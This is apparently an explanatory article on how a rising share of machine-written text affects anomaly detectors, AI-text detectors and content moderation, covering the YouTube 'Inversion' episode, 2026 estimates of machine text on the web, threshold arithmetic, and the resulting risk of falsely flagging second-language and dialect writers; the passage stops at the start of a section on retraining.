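# Anomaly detection and content moderation when most text is machine-generated

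## What does it mean for machine text to become the norm?

Anomaly detection is the branch of statistics and machine learning that looks for unusual items. Content moderation is deciding which posts, comments and messages a platform will carry, and large platforms do much of it with software. Both depend on some model of ordinary writing, which programs build from the text they receive. A growing share of this text is machine text, meaning text produced mainly by a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots). The rest is human text, produced mainly by a person. A program that learns what is normal from mostly machine text may start to flag human text as unusual. People who write in a second language, in a dialect or in a distinctive style would be the most likely to be flagged.

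The idea that machine activity could become the norm is older than chatbots, and it first attracted attention over video views. In August 2018 the New York Times published an investigation into the sale of fake YouTube views, which sellers generate with bots that imitate human visitors. Tubefilter's *It’s Still Shockingly Easy To Buy (And Sell) Fake YouTube Views* (2018) describes how a Times reporter tested the trade with 13 videos made from clips of presidential speeches, uploaded to a new channel with no subscribers. According to the news site Rappler's summary of the investigation, YouTube had as many fake views as real ones at one point in 2013, and engineers feared that their automated detection would begin to treat fake views as real and real views as fake, an event they called "the Inversion".

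Max Read's *How Much of the Internet Is Fake?*, published in New York magazine in December 2018, retold the episode with credit to the Times and brought it to a much wider audience. Read explained the supposed mechanism on the radio programme On the Media, in *When the Internet Is Mostly Fake*. In his account, YouTube's systems sampled behaviour on the site, classified the majority's behaviour as human and flagged the minority as possible robots. Once robots approached half of all traffic, the systems were close to classifying robots as human and flagging humans as possible robots.

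The YouTube episode is good evidence that people who ran a detection system thought the reversal could happen, but it does not show that it did. Read told On the Media that on YouTube the Inversion "never quite happened", and by 2018 the company put fake views at under 1% of the total, according to Rappler. The details are also uncertain, because Read's article says bots made up half of traffic, while in the interview he said the attack was only "brushing up against" that level, and the description of the detection system comes from a journalist rather than an engineer.

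Read also used the word more loosely. In Spokane Public Radio's *How Much Of The Internet Is Fake?* (2018), the Inversion is the point at which people themselves start to mistake real things for fake ones. Read's example was a viral accusation that Netflix had faked a wave of jokes about its film *Bird Box*. The jokes came from ordinary people who liked the film. In this sense, the Inversion is a loss of trust among readers. The engineers feared a problem with a program and the data it learned from, which can be stated much more exactly.

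### How a program learns what is normal

Many AI-text detectors, programs that score how likely a text is to be machine-generated, are classifiers that learn from labelled examples. For example, a developer might collect ten thousand essays by students and ten thousand by a language model, label each one, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program until it separates the two groups as well as it can.

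An anomaly detector usually learns from only one group of examples, the normal ones. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as "an observation that deviates considerably from some concept of normality". In practice, the detector estimates how probable each kind of item is among the normal data and flags the improbable ones. Unlike a classifier, which separates two known groups, it treats anything outside the normal group as suspect, including things nobody thought of when building it. This is useful because examples of fraud or abuse are scarce, and a new fraud may look nothing like earlier ones.

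Both kinds of program normally produce a score, and someone picks a threshold above which the system flags an item. A false positive is an innocent item that the system flags, and a missed detection is an item that it should have flagged but didn't. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent items that the system flags. At a rate of 1%, an AI-text detector that checks 20,000 essays by human students wrongly flags about 200 of them. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases missed detections, and lowering it does the reverse, so the right setting depends on which error does more harm. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009) point out in *Anomaly Detection*, a standard survey, that when a system handles millions of items, a few per cent of false alarms can overwhelm the analyst who has to check them.

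Operators often set an anomaly detector's threshold from the data itself. For example, they may set it to flag the most unusual 1% of a reference set, the collection of texts that defines what is normal. The detector will then flag about 1% of any similar stream, even if nothing is wrong with any of the texts, and whose texts it flags will depend on who else is writing.

One common score for text is perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model assigns a probability to each word (strictly, each token, which is a word or part of one) based on the words before it. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average of the logarithms of these probabilities. If every word in a passage had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10; at one in a thousand, it would be 1,000. "Thank you for your help" therefore scores much lower than "Thank you for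 your trombone".

Anomaly detectors and AI-text detectors can use perplexity in opposite ways. An anomaly detector can flag text with high perplexity, because the model assigns such text low probability. Ruff and colleagues give negative log-likelihood, from which perplexity is calculated, as an example of an anomaly score. Some AI-text detectors instead flag text with low perplexity, because language models tend to produce words that language models rate as probable.

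### Normal by rule and normal by count

"Normal" can mean what ought to be there or what is mostly there. In their mathematical treatment of anomaly detection, Ruff and colleagues distinguish the true law of normal behaviour in a setting from the process that generates the data a program sees. They note that people can sometimes set the law of normal behaviour themselves, as they do in a legal code. A school that requires students to write their own essays makes human text normal by rule, but the most common kind of text there depends on what students hand in.

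Designers of anomaly detectors commonly assume that their training data are all normal. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) is one of many works to note that these data often contain unnoticed anomalies. Such contamination is usually assumed to be a small part of the sample that blurs the boundary around the normal data. Machine text, if treated as contamination, could make up most of the sample.

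Chandola and colleagues had described this weakness four years before YouTube's scare, in which engineers feared an extreme case of it. They wrote that anomaly detectors that work without labels rely on normal items being far more frequent than anomalies, and have a high rate of false alarms when that assumption is false.

Machine text becomes the norm for a program when it makes up most of the text the program uses as its reference. This can happen even if machine text doesn't dominate the web as a whole. Most of the text on a site full of product descriptions could be machine-generated while a poetry forum stayed almost entirely human. The date of the reference set matters too. A detector trained on text gathered in 2015 and never updated would keep a human norm however much machine text it later processed, but it would also treat every new turn of phrase as strange. If it were instead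 retrained each week on incoming text, its norm would change as that text changed.

There are good reasons to relearn what counts as normal, since slang changes and new subjects come up. Chandola and colleagues list the drift of normal behaviour among the basic difficulties of the field. But relearning that lets in new slang also lets in machine text. Ruff and colleagues illustrate the underlying problem with cats. To a program that has learned what cats look like, a dog is an anomaly in the strict sense, because it comes from a different source. A LaPerm, which is a rare breed of cat, is an outlier. A newly bred kind of cat is a novelty, and the program should be updated to include it. The methods for finding all three are essentially the same, so an operator cannot tell from a low probability alone whether a text is an intrusion, a new development or the work of a legitimate but unusual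 writer.

A classifier with fixed labels is safer in one respect, because if its trainers labeled the student essays as human, an influx of machine essays does not reverse those labels. The classifier can still make mistakes when the texts it is used on differ from its training data.

### Three ways the text can change

That difference is called distribution shift, and the terms for its varieties are inconsistent. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, complained that researchers used several names for the same idea and gave different ideas the same name. For text, the clearest way to distinguish the varieties is by what has changed.

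The mix of classes may change even if the classes themselves do not. Suppose that one essay in ten on a homework site was machine text last year and six in ten are this year, while students and the language model write as they did before. This change can matter even for a good classifier. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe a program trained on two equally common classes and then used on data where their ratio is 80 to 20. Although neither class has changed, the best boundary between them has, because an ambiguous item is now more likely to belong to the larger class.

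The texts within a class may change. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a spam filter that works well until spammers write messages unlike earlier ones. An AI-text detector has the same problem whenever a company releases a model with a new style. The human class can change too. If students pick up stock phrases from chatbots, their writing becomes more like machine text even though they still write it themselves.

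What counts as machine text may change. For example, if a student asks a language model to correct the grammar in an essay, the rules might count the result as human text one year and machine text the next. A detector that classifies the essay as human text would then become wrong, even though the essay has not changed.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) calls these changes prevalence shift when the mix of classes changes, manifestation shift when the contents of a class change, and annotation shift when the label changes. Prevalence shift is the easiest to correct. *Dive into Deep Learning* explains that if only the mix has changed, an operator can estimate the new proportions from the classifier's outputs and its known error rates, and correct for them. If the meaning of the label has changed drastically, the operator has little choice but to collect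 new labels and retrain the classifier.

A rise in machine text can also be a different kind of shift for different programs. For an AI-text detector, which classifies text as human or machine, it changes the proportions of the classes. For a moderation program that classifies text as "abusive" or "acceptable", it changes which texts arrive, while what counts as abuse may stay the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) illustrates it with two platforms that carry different posts, although a given post probably expresses the same sentiment on either. Machine text can therefore affect a moderation program even if the program was never meant to detect it.

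### Two ways to flag the wrong person

Suppose a student who learned English as a second language writes an essay in plain, regular sentences, with common words in their expected order. An AI-text detector labels the essay machine-generated because it is predictable. Another writer posts a comment in African American English, a variety with its own grammar and vocabulary that many Black Americans speak. An anomaly detector queues the comment for review because little else in the stream looks like it.

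The essay and the comment are both false positives, written by people who did nothing wrong, but the reasons they were flagged are nearly opposite. The essay looks like machine text, while the comment is unusual in a stream made up mostly of machine text. Perplexity is low for the essay and high for the comment.

False positives by resemblance and false positives by rarity also respond differently to the machine share, the fraction of a stream that is machine text. An AI-text detector with a fixed threshold flags the same proportion of second-language essays whether the machine share is 5% or 95%, as long as the essays themselves stay the same. False positives by rarity can grow with the machine share, because each new machine text in the reference set makes a comment written in dialect slightly more unusual. An audit that finds a detector misjudges second-language essays is evidence of false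 positives by resemblance. It does not show that the YouTube engineers' fear, which was about rarity, has come true for text.

Confusing the two errors can do harm, because fixing one may worsen the other. Suppose a discussion site runs both an AI-text detector and an anomaly detector. After second-language users complain, it raises the AI-text detector's threshold. Fewer of them are falsely accused, but more machine text gets through, and if the anomaly detector retrains on whatever gets through, dialect comments become rarer by comparison. The site could instead try to protect dialect speakers by using the AI-text detector to remove machine text from the anomaly detector's reference set. Human writing would then count for more in the definition of normal. But the AI-text detector would also remove plain second-language writing that it mistakes for machine text, so the anomaly detector would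 learn a norm in which such writing hardly appears. The harm from either policy depends on the thresholds and on how often the site retrains the programs.

When most text is machine-generated, writers who try to avoid an AI-text detector risk being flagged by an anomaly detector, and vice versa. A student can use odder words and more irregular sentences so that an essay looks less like machine text, but this makes it look more like an anomaly. If a commenter asks a chatbot to rewrite a post in standard English, it will look like everything else in the stream, and an AI-text detector will have good reason to flag it.

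## How much online text is machine-written?

In August 2026, about a quarter of web pages with more than a few lines of text contained writing that a language model had produced or edited. Machine text made up about half of new English-language articles. Other estimates from 2026 range from 10% to 35%, mainly because researchers counted different things.

### New pages and old ones

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May 2026, gives the highest figure. It estimates that 49.9% of new English-language articles were mainly machine-written in the first quarter of 2026. The share was 35.9% a year after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, reached 48% after two years, and stayed close to half from early 2025. Graphite ran a random sample of 55,400 articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, through three commercial AI-text detectors (Pangram, GPTZero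 and Copyleaks) and averaged the results. Graphite is a marketing agency that helps companies attract visitors from search engines, so it has a commercial interest in how machine-written articles perform.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center essay, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) got a much lower figure from the same archive. They sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots taken between January 2021 and July 2026, and scored them with Open Pangram, a downloadable detector from the company behind one of Graphite's three detectors. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages showed significant signs of machine authorship or editing. The share was 35% among pages in that sample published after ChatGPT's release.

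Both figures can be right because old pages stay online. If a site has 900 pages from before 2022 and its owner adds 100 more, half of them machine-written, then machine text makes up 50% of the new pages but only 5% of the site. The 35% figure is less certain. Only 10% to 15% of pages in each snapshot carry a publication date that a program can read, and Pew Research Center notes in the essay's methodology that these pages are not a random subset of the web.

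Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, reached a similar figure for new pages with a different method. They sampled pages from the Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of websites, and used the oldest copy of each page, taking its archive date as an approximate publication date. They then ran a commercial Pangram detector on the longest paragraph of each English page, excluding pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of new sites as machine-generated or machine-assisted, up from zero before ChatGPT.

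### Articles, pages and sites

Graphite's estimate of half applies only to articles, not to all web pages. To enter its sample, a page needed a publication date and code that labels it as an article for search engines, so a restaurant's menu or a club's minutes would rarely qualify. Publishers who add this code probably care more than most about search traffic, and cheap machine text is especially attractive to them.

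Visokay, Pan and colleagues made the broadest measurement in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). They analysed 5.1 million pages, in every language, from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that 23.6% of pages in the last snapshot, and 32.8% of those entirely in English, contained text that a language model had written or edited.

That English figure is more than three times the one from Bestvater and colleagues, although both teams relied mainly on Open Pangram and their last snapshots were a month apart. Part of the gap arises because Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text (about 80 English words), which excludes login screens and pages that are mostly menus. They estimate that the detector would have flagged 13% to 19% if they had counted every English page and left the menus in. This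 is still above 10%, and the choice of threshold probably explains much of the remaining gap. On English pages from before 2022, which are nearly all human text, Visokay and colleagues' version of the test flagged 4.5%, while Pew's flagged about 1%.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found that 20.9% of the sites it studied from Common Crawl's January to July 2026 archives were mostly machine text, up from 2.0% in late 2022. It covered only sites made up of informational prose, such as news, tutorials and product descriptions. It judged each site on 15 pages, because a detector that is often wrong about one page is much more reliable across many pages from the same source. The paper treats 20.9% as a lower bound because the free detector it used misses text from the newest language models.

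Graphite's count levelled off while the others kept growing. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of pages with machine-written or machine-edited text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share of all pages can keep rising while the share of new articles stays level, because new articles are added to the old ones. But a steady share of new articles would not by itself make the rise speed up. Probably either machine text is spreading on kinds of page that Graphite does not count, or owners are using language models to rewrite existing pages.

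### Correcting for the detector's errors

These counts all start from the share of texts that a detector flags, which differs from the share that really are machine text. Let π be the true machine share, d the detection rate (the fraction of machine texts that the detector flags) and f the false-positive rate. The detector flags some texts of each kind, so

flagged share = πd + (1 − π)f

Solving for π gives the correction, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen correction:

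true share = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

Suppose a detector catches 95% of machine-written texts (an assumed rate) and wrongly flags 4.2% of human-written ones. If it flags 50% of all texts, the true machine-written share is (0.50 − 0.042) / (0.95 − 0.042), or about 50%. If it flags 10%, the true share is only about 6%. When human and machine texts are equally common, the human texts flagged by mistake roughly offset the machine texts missed. When machine text is scarce, mistaken flags far outnumber misses, so the flagged share overstates the true share.

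The 4.2% is the false-positive rate Graphite measured for Surfer, the detector behind its 2025 count, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). In Graphite's 2026 tests, the newer detectors each wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT. Each also missed, on average, fewer than 2% of the articles Graphite had generated with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Correcting for error rates this low barely changes the 49.9%.

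For the Pew figure, the detection rate matters more. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the 10% flagged would mean that about 9.6% was machine-written if the detector caught 95% of machine text, or about 13% if it caught only 72%. Visokay and colleagues measured a detection rate of roughly 72% for Open Pangram on machine-written English from test collections that were new to it, although they used a different threshold.

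A detector's error rate also depends on the texts it is tested on. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of the human-written texts in a test collection. At that threshold, it flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022, and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. The mistakes clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered the detector more than the prose did. The team therefore estimated separate false-positive rates by language, page length and type of site.

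A harder problem is that nobody can measure the false-positive rate on today's web in the same way. Before 2022, almost every flag was a mistake, because there was almost no machine text to find. Since then, a rise in flags could mean more machine text, or it could mean that the detector misjudges human writers more often. Visokay and colleagues allowed for a single change in error rates after 2021. When they instead let the false-positive rate drift gradually, in a trial on a small part of the data, the estimate for the end of the period fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed. Both versions fitted the data about equally well.

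The agreement between studies is also weaker evidence than it appears, because four of the five counts depend at least partly on detectors from one company, Pangram, which supported three of the research teams with a grant, credits or access to its tools. A weakness shared by its detectors would push all four counts in the same direction, and Visokay and colleagues found that two Pangram detectors tend to miss the same machine-written texts. For the fifth count, He and Govindan used Binoculars, a free detector based on perplexity, and also found steep growth since 2022. The upward trend is therefore better supported than any one percentage.

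### Text with two authors

People often write with the help of a language model, and studies differ in when they count the result as machine-written. Graphite generally counts an article if most of it appears to be machine-written or machine-assisted. Bestvater and colleagues count any page that scores at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine). Visokay and colleagues include human writing that a model has revised. He and Govindan try to exclude it, and they tested this by having language models polish the text of 328 human-written sites. Their program classified at most three of the sites as machine text in any trial.

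Detectors also disagree about text that people write with the help of current language models. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on 258 such essays and scientific texts, in which the model had typically written about three-quarters of the words. Open Pangram flagged 94% of the texts and Binoculars flagged 34%. Binoculars missed many texts that the model had mostly written, while the Pangram detectors flagged at least 25% of the texts in which the model had written less than a quarter of the words.

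In Graphite's study, the detector GPTZero labelled 6.4% of articles as mixed, and another detector, Pangram, found machine-assisted text in 1.9%. These numbers are surprisingly low if many writers use chatbots to draft or edit, and Graphite did not test the detectors on machine drafts that people had revised. Some assistance also leaves little trace in the wording. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* points out that a writer may use a language model only for the outline.

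In an article by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the UCLA computer scientist Stefano Soatto says of human and machine writing: "At this point, it's a symbiosis more than a dichotomy." The correction for detector error does not account for text that mixes the two, because it assumes that every text is either human-written or machine-written. Even with a perfect record of who typed each word, two researchers could report different machine shares if only one of them counted edited text as machine-written.

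### Are people starting to write like language models?

Machine text covers a narrower range of meaning than human text. Dolezal and colleagues converted each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared pages in pairs. The average similarity was 33% higher among machine-generated or machine-assisted pages (0.070) than among the others (0.053). Both numbers are low because two random web pages seldom have much in common. The machine pages also scored about twice as high on average for positive sentiment.

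Some of this similarity may reflect what people use language models for. Machine text is most common on commercial sites, and sales pages may resemble one another whether a person or a model writes them.

The evidence on style is mixed. In a survey by Dolezal and colleagues, 83% of American adults agreed that individual writing styles are giving way to a generic voice online. But when the team compared pages by their three-character sequences, they found no significant link between the share of machine-written text in a given month and how alike the pages were. This measure of style is crude and could have missed a real change. Studies of narrower kinds of text do find differences. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) summarises research in which machine-written reviews were more readable and coherent than human ones but less specific and less emotional.

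Writing habits typical of language models have become more common across the web. Bestvater and colleagues compared recent pages with pages from 2023 and found that em dashes were about twice as frequent and that words such as "delve" and "testament" had more than doubled. The pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled but was still rare. These counts combine human and machine writing, so an increase in machine-written text would raise them even if people wrote as they did before.

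Experiments give more direct evidence that people write more alike when they use a language model. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction, reviews several of them. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays by different people were less diverse when written with a model trained to follow instructions. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model made individual stories better but more similar. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that language models made the writing more uniform and less complex but kept the core content intact.

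*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites evidence that writing converges even when people use models from different companies. It also cites research in which students who already enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking to the model's output, while those who struggled were more likely to adopt its text wholesale. The convergence may therefore be strongest among the least confident writers.

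These studies are about people writing with a model's help. It is much less certain that people have absorbed the model's style and now use it unaided. If they have, detectors will flag more of their unaided writing than they did before 2022, and a correction based on pages from before 2022 will overstate the machine-written share.

### Which streams are mostly machine text?

By all of these estimates, most text on the web is not machine-generated. About half of the new English articles that Graphite counts are. The share must be well above half in some narrower streams, since a fifth of the informational sites that He and Govindan examined in 2026 consist mostly of machine text.

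Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of pages on .com domains contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026, compared with 14.6% on .org and about 6% on .edu and .gov. They also ranked domains by how many important sites link to them. The share was 27.5% in the least-linked 90% of domains, which include many small businesses and personal sites, and 11.6% among the several hundred most-linked domains. About 17% of pages with no English contained machine text, but this figure is less reliable because only one detector scored them, and it missed most of the non-English machine text in tests. They also cite an audit of 186,000 articles from American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which found signs of machine text in roughly 9%, mostly in small local papers.

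The share of machine-written text also differs between what people read and what gets published. For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, Graphite collected the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. Using the detector Surfer, it classified 14% of the articles as machine-generated, and only 7% of those in first place. Correcting for the error rates that Graphite measured for Surfer would lower the 14% to about 10%. Graphite suspects that poor search rankings explain why the machine-generated share of new articles stopped growing.

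Searchers still come across machine text regularly. In 2025, He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to queries on Bing and found that 13.6% of the sites they could classify were mostly machine text. For about two-thirds of the queries, the top 20 results included at least one such site.

The share of text written by machines is also different from the share of web traffic that comes from bots, the kind of figure behind the YouTube scare. Traffic consists of visits and requests, most of which create no text. A person can also post a machine-written article by hand, which wouldn't count as bot traffic.

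Researchers know much less about posts and comments, which make up a large part of what moderators handle. The estimates by Visokay and colleagues exclude many of the major social media platforms, anything behind a login, and individual posts, comments and reviews that are too short for detectors to judge reliably. When Dolezal and colleagues tested the detector Binoculars on human texts of ten words or fewer, it flagged 35% of them as machine-written. Researchers have studied machine text on particular social platforms, but a count from one platform may not hold for another, and the web-wide figures do not extend to any of them.

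## Why does a larger machine share change who gets flagged?

When the machine share rises, a human writer's risk of being wrongly flagged can stay the same or grow many times larger, depending on how the system sets its threshold and what text it uses to define normal. Four simplified cases show how this works, using illustrative numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Three of the cases are snapshots of a stream at a given machine share. The table gives the percentage of human texts that each system flags.

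| How the system decides | Machine share 10% | Machine share 50% | Machine share 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-text detector with a fixed threshold | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| AI-text detector with its threshold reset for best accuracy | 1.8% | 16% | 54% |
| Anomaly detector that flags the rarest 5% of the stream, if all human text is rarer than machine text | 5.6% | 10% | 50% |

The remaining case is a system that retrains on the text it has kept, where the effect builds up over time.

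### A fixed threshold

Suppose an AI-text detector catches 95% of machine texts and wrongly flags 2% of human ones, and its operator never touches the threshold. In a stream of 10,000 texts with a machine share of 10%, it flags 950 machine texts and 180 human ones, so 84% of its flags are correct. At a machine share of 50%, it flags 4,750 machine texts and 100 human ones, and 98% of its flags are correct. At 90%, the numbers are 8,550 and 20, and 99.8% are correct. With d for the detection rate and f for the false-positive rate, the general formula is

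share of flags that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The detector wrongly flags fewer people only because fewer people are in the stream. A text written by a person still has a 2% chance of being flagged. The 99.8% is the probability that a flagged text is machine-generated. An operator who looks only at that figure may decide that flags no longer need checking, which would leave the 20 human writers worse off than when the detector seemed less reliable.

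The 2% is also an average. If the detector flags 1% of texts by nine-tenths of writers and 11% of texts by the other tenth, the average is still 2%. With a fixed threshold, the gap between the two groups stays the same at every machine share.

This assumes that only the mix of human and machine text changes. If people started to write more like language models, the detector would flag more than 2% of human texts even if its threshold stayed the same.

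### A threshold reset for accuracy

An operator who wants as few errors as possible has a good reason to move the threshold when the mix changes, because an ambiguous text is more likely to come from the larger class. Bayes' theorem gives the exact rule. Write p(x|machine) for how common a text like x is among machine texts, and p(x|human) for how common it is among human texts. The probability that x is machine text is then

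P(machine|x) = π·p(x|machine) / [π·p(x|machine) + (1 − π)·p(x|human)]

To make the fewest errors, the system should flag x whenever this probability is above one half, which happens when

p(x|machine) / p(x|human) > (1 − π) / π

The left side depends on the text, and the right side depends only on the machine share. When the machine share is 10%, the system flags a text only if it is more than nine times as typical of machine writing as of human writing. At 50%, the text only has to be more typical of machine writing than of human writing. At 90%, it only has to be more than one-ninth as typical of machine writing as of human writing, so the system flags even a text that is eight times as typical of human writing.

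The effect on people depends on how well the detector separates the two kinds of text. Suppose it gives human texts scores that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) around 0, and machine texts scores around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio on the left is then e^(2x − 2) for a text with score x, and the best threshold is

x = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − π) / π]

As the machine share rises from 10% to 50% to 90%, this falls from 2.1 to 1.0 to −0.1, and the share of human texts above the threshold rises from 1.8% to 16% to 54%.

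Resetting the threshold improves overall accuracy, which is the operator's own standard. At a machine share of 90%, the new threshold classifies 93% of all texts correctly. The threshold that was best at 10% would classify only about 51% correctly, because it would catch 46% of machine texts. But the new threshold also wrongly flags more of the few human texts that remain. In every thousand texts, 100 are human, and the system flags 54 of them.

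This is a standard procedure in statistics. In the experiments in *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017), a program estimates the new proportions of the classes and resets the threshold to the value that would maximise accuracy if the estimate were right. An operator rarely knows the machine share, and even careful measurements of the web differ widely. If the true share were 50% but the operator believed it was 70%, the system in the example would flag 28% of human texts instead of 16%.

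Retraining a classifier can also, in effect, lower its threshold, even if nobody changes the number. A classifier absorbs the proportions of its training data, so retraining it on a recent sample with more machine text makes it readier to call a text machine-generated. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) describes a detector with this bias, trained on texts of which only 29% were human. On its scale from 0 (human) to 1 (machine), the best threshold was 0.8674, well above the usual 0.5. The imbalance probably explains only part of this, since a perfectly calibrated detector with the same training data would need a threshold of 0.71 on an evenly mixed stream. Whatever the cause, anyone who used the detector at 0.5 would wrongly flag too many people.

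The rule for fewest errors treats a false accusation and a missed machine text as equally bad. If a false accusation is k times as bad, the right side of the inequality becomes k(1 − π)/π. In the example, bringing the false-positive rate at a 90% machine share back down to 1.8% would require the operator to count a false accusation as 81 times as bad as a miss. The detector would then catch fewer than half of machine texts. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) accounts for both changes in the mix and errors that are not equally bad in medical decisions, and a school or platform could do the same.

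Even with a high cost ratio, the share of human texts flagged rises with the machine share, though from a much lower starting level. With the ratio fixed at 81, the system would flag 0.07% of human texts at a machine share of 50% and 1.8% at 90%. Only a limit on the false-positive rate itself, which amounts to a fixed threshold, would keep a writer's risk steady.

Resetting the threshold never reverses the detector's scoring. As long as its training data is labelled correctly, the detector still gives machine texts higher scores than human ones, and the new false positives are the people whose writing most resembles machine text. A writer with a score of −2, far from anything a language model produces, is still not flagged even at a machine share of 99%.

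### Rarity in a mixed stream

An anomaly detector that learns from an unlabelled stream has no such protection. It estimates how common each kind of text is in the stream as a whole, which is

p(x) = π·p(x|machine) + (1 − π)·p(x|human)

If language models hardly ever produce a certain kind of text, nearly all of its probability comes from human writing. That probability therefore falls in proportion to the human share of the stream, even if people write exactly as they did before.

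Suppose a dialect makes up 10% of human text, language models never write in it, and the detector flags any kind of text that makes up less than 4% of the stream. With no machine text, the dialect is 10% of the stream and isn't flagged. At a machine share of 50%, it is 5% of the stream and still isn't flagged. Once the machine share passes 60%, the dialect falls below 4% and the detector flags every text in it. A real detector would rarely have such a sharp cutoff, but it would also flag more of the dialect as the machine share rose.

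The result depends on how much machine text is in the dialect. If at least 4% were, the dialect could never fall below the cut-off. If 1% were, it would fall below the cut-off at a machine share of about 67% instead of 60%.

Many systems instead flag a fixed fraction of the stream, perhaps because reviewers have time for only so many texts. Suppose that every human text is rarer than every machine text, and that the system flags a fraction b of the stream. All of its flags fall on human texts, as long as there are enough of them to fill the quota. The share of human text it flags is

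b / (1 − π)

With b at 5%, the system flags 5% of human text when there is no machine text, 10% when the machine share is 50%, and 50% when it is 90%. At 95%, it flags everything people write and nothing machines write, which is the text equivalent of what YouTube's engineers feared.

Assuming that every human text is rarer is extreme, but a weaker assumption still produces a large effect. If only half of the flags fell on human texts at a machine share of 90%, the system would flag 25% of human text. If rarity were unrelated to who wrote a text, the system would flag 5% of human text and 5% of machine text at any machine share.

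Experiments outside text support the basic mechanism. In *FairOD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020) simulated data from two groups of equal size, then gradually shrank one relative to the other. The smaller group's anomaly scores rose, and the detector flagged its members at a growing rate compared with the majority. They also point out that when reviewers have limited time, spending too much of it on a minority leaves too little for the majority. In the quota example, reviewers would never see a machine text.

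*Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024) reports a similar pattern in photographs of faces. Many of the images that the detector marked as outliers showed African Americans, who made up less than 15% of the dataset. The paper suggests that the program could store only limited information and used it on the features of larger groups. It also suggests that a detector may flag a group too often because its members vary widely in something irrelevant, such as the hats they wear. If human writing varies more than machine writing, people could be flagged too often even before they become a minority. But both explanations are conjectures about images, and nobody has shown that they apply to text.

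Robust statistics, a common defence against contaminated data, can make the reversal more complete. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) illustrates the defence with five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. If someone records the fourth as 63.1, the mean jumps from 6.29 to 17.65. The usual test, which counts how many standard deviations each value is from the mean, misses the mistake because the wrong value also inflates the standard deviation. The median stays at 6.28, and a test based on the median detects the wrong value.

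Robust methods like this one fit the majority of the data, so they work only when most of the data are good. If three of the five measurements were close to 63, the median would be too, and the test would flag the two correct values. If human and machine texts formed distinct clusters, a robust detector on a stream of mostly machine text would fit the machine text closely and flag the human texts. A cruder method, whose estimate of normal blended the two clusters, might flag fewer people.

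A larger machine share doesn't change who gets flagged if the operator calculates p(x) from a fixed collection of human text, because p(x) then doesn't depend on that share.

### Which text is rarer?

Human text is likely to be the rarer kind because of how language models generate text. A rule called a decoding strategy uses the model's probabilities to pick each token. *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out that common decoding strategies favour probable sequences. Even a model that had learned the patterns of human writing perfectly would therefore produce too much of what is common and too little of what is unusual. The paper also found that a model is much more confident when predicting text it generated itself than text it has not seen.

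But the decoding strategy can reverse the result. Drayson and colleagues repeatedly trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on data that included its own output, and measured the perplexity of its writing with a version trained on human text. When GPT-2 chose only among the 50 most probable tokens at each step, perplexity fell from one round to the next and varied less between texts. When it sampled from all tokens in proportion to their probability, perplexity rose and varied more, because the model produced more and more incoherent text. An anomaly detector that uses human text as its norm would flag much of this incoherent text and treat the human writing around it as ordinary.

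Whether machine text is simpler may also depend on the task. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) had several language models write labelled examples for training other programs, and measured how easily a program learned them. Most sets of machine-written examples were easier to learn than the human ones for recognising sentiment and emotion, but they were much harder for analysing the grammatical structure of sentences. The grammar examples were probably harder more because the language models often got the labels wrong than because the sentences were strange. Ease of learning is also only a loose guide to how rare a text is.

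An operator cannot assume that human text is the rarer kind in every stream. If machine text is more anomalous than human text, a detector that flags a fixed 5% of the stream will flag mostly machine text. As the machine share grows, machine text will fill more of that 5%, and less human text will be flagged.

### Retraining on what the filter kept

The system's mistakes can affect the text it sees later, which the discussion so far has left out. This happens if the system retrains on whatever it let through, or if someone uses that text to train a language model that then writes part of the next stream.

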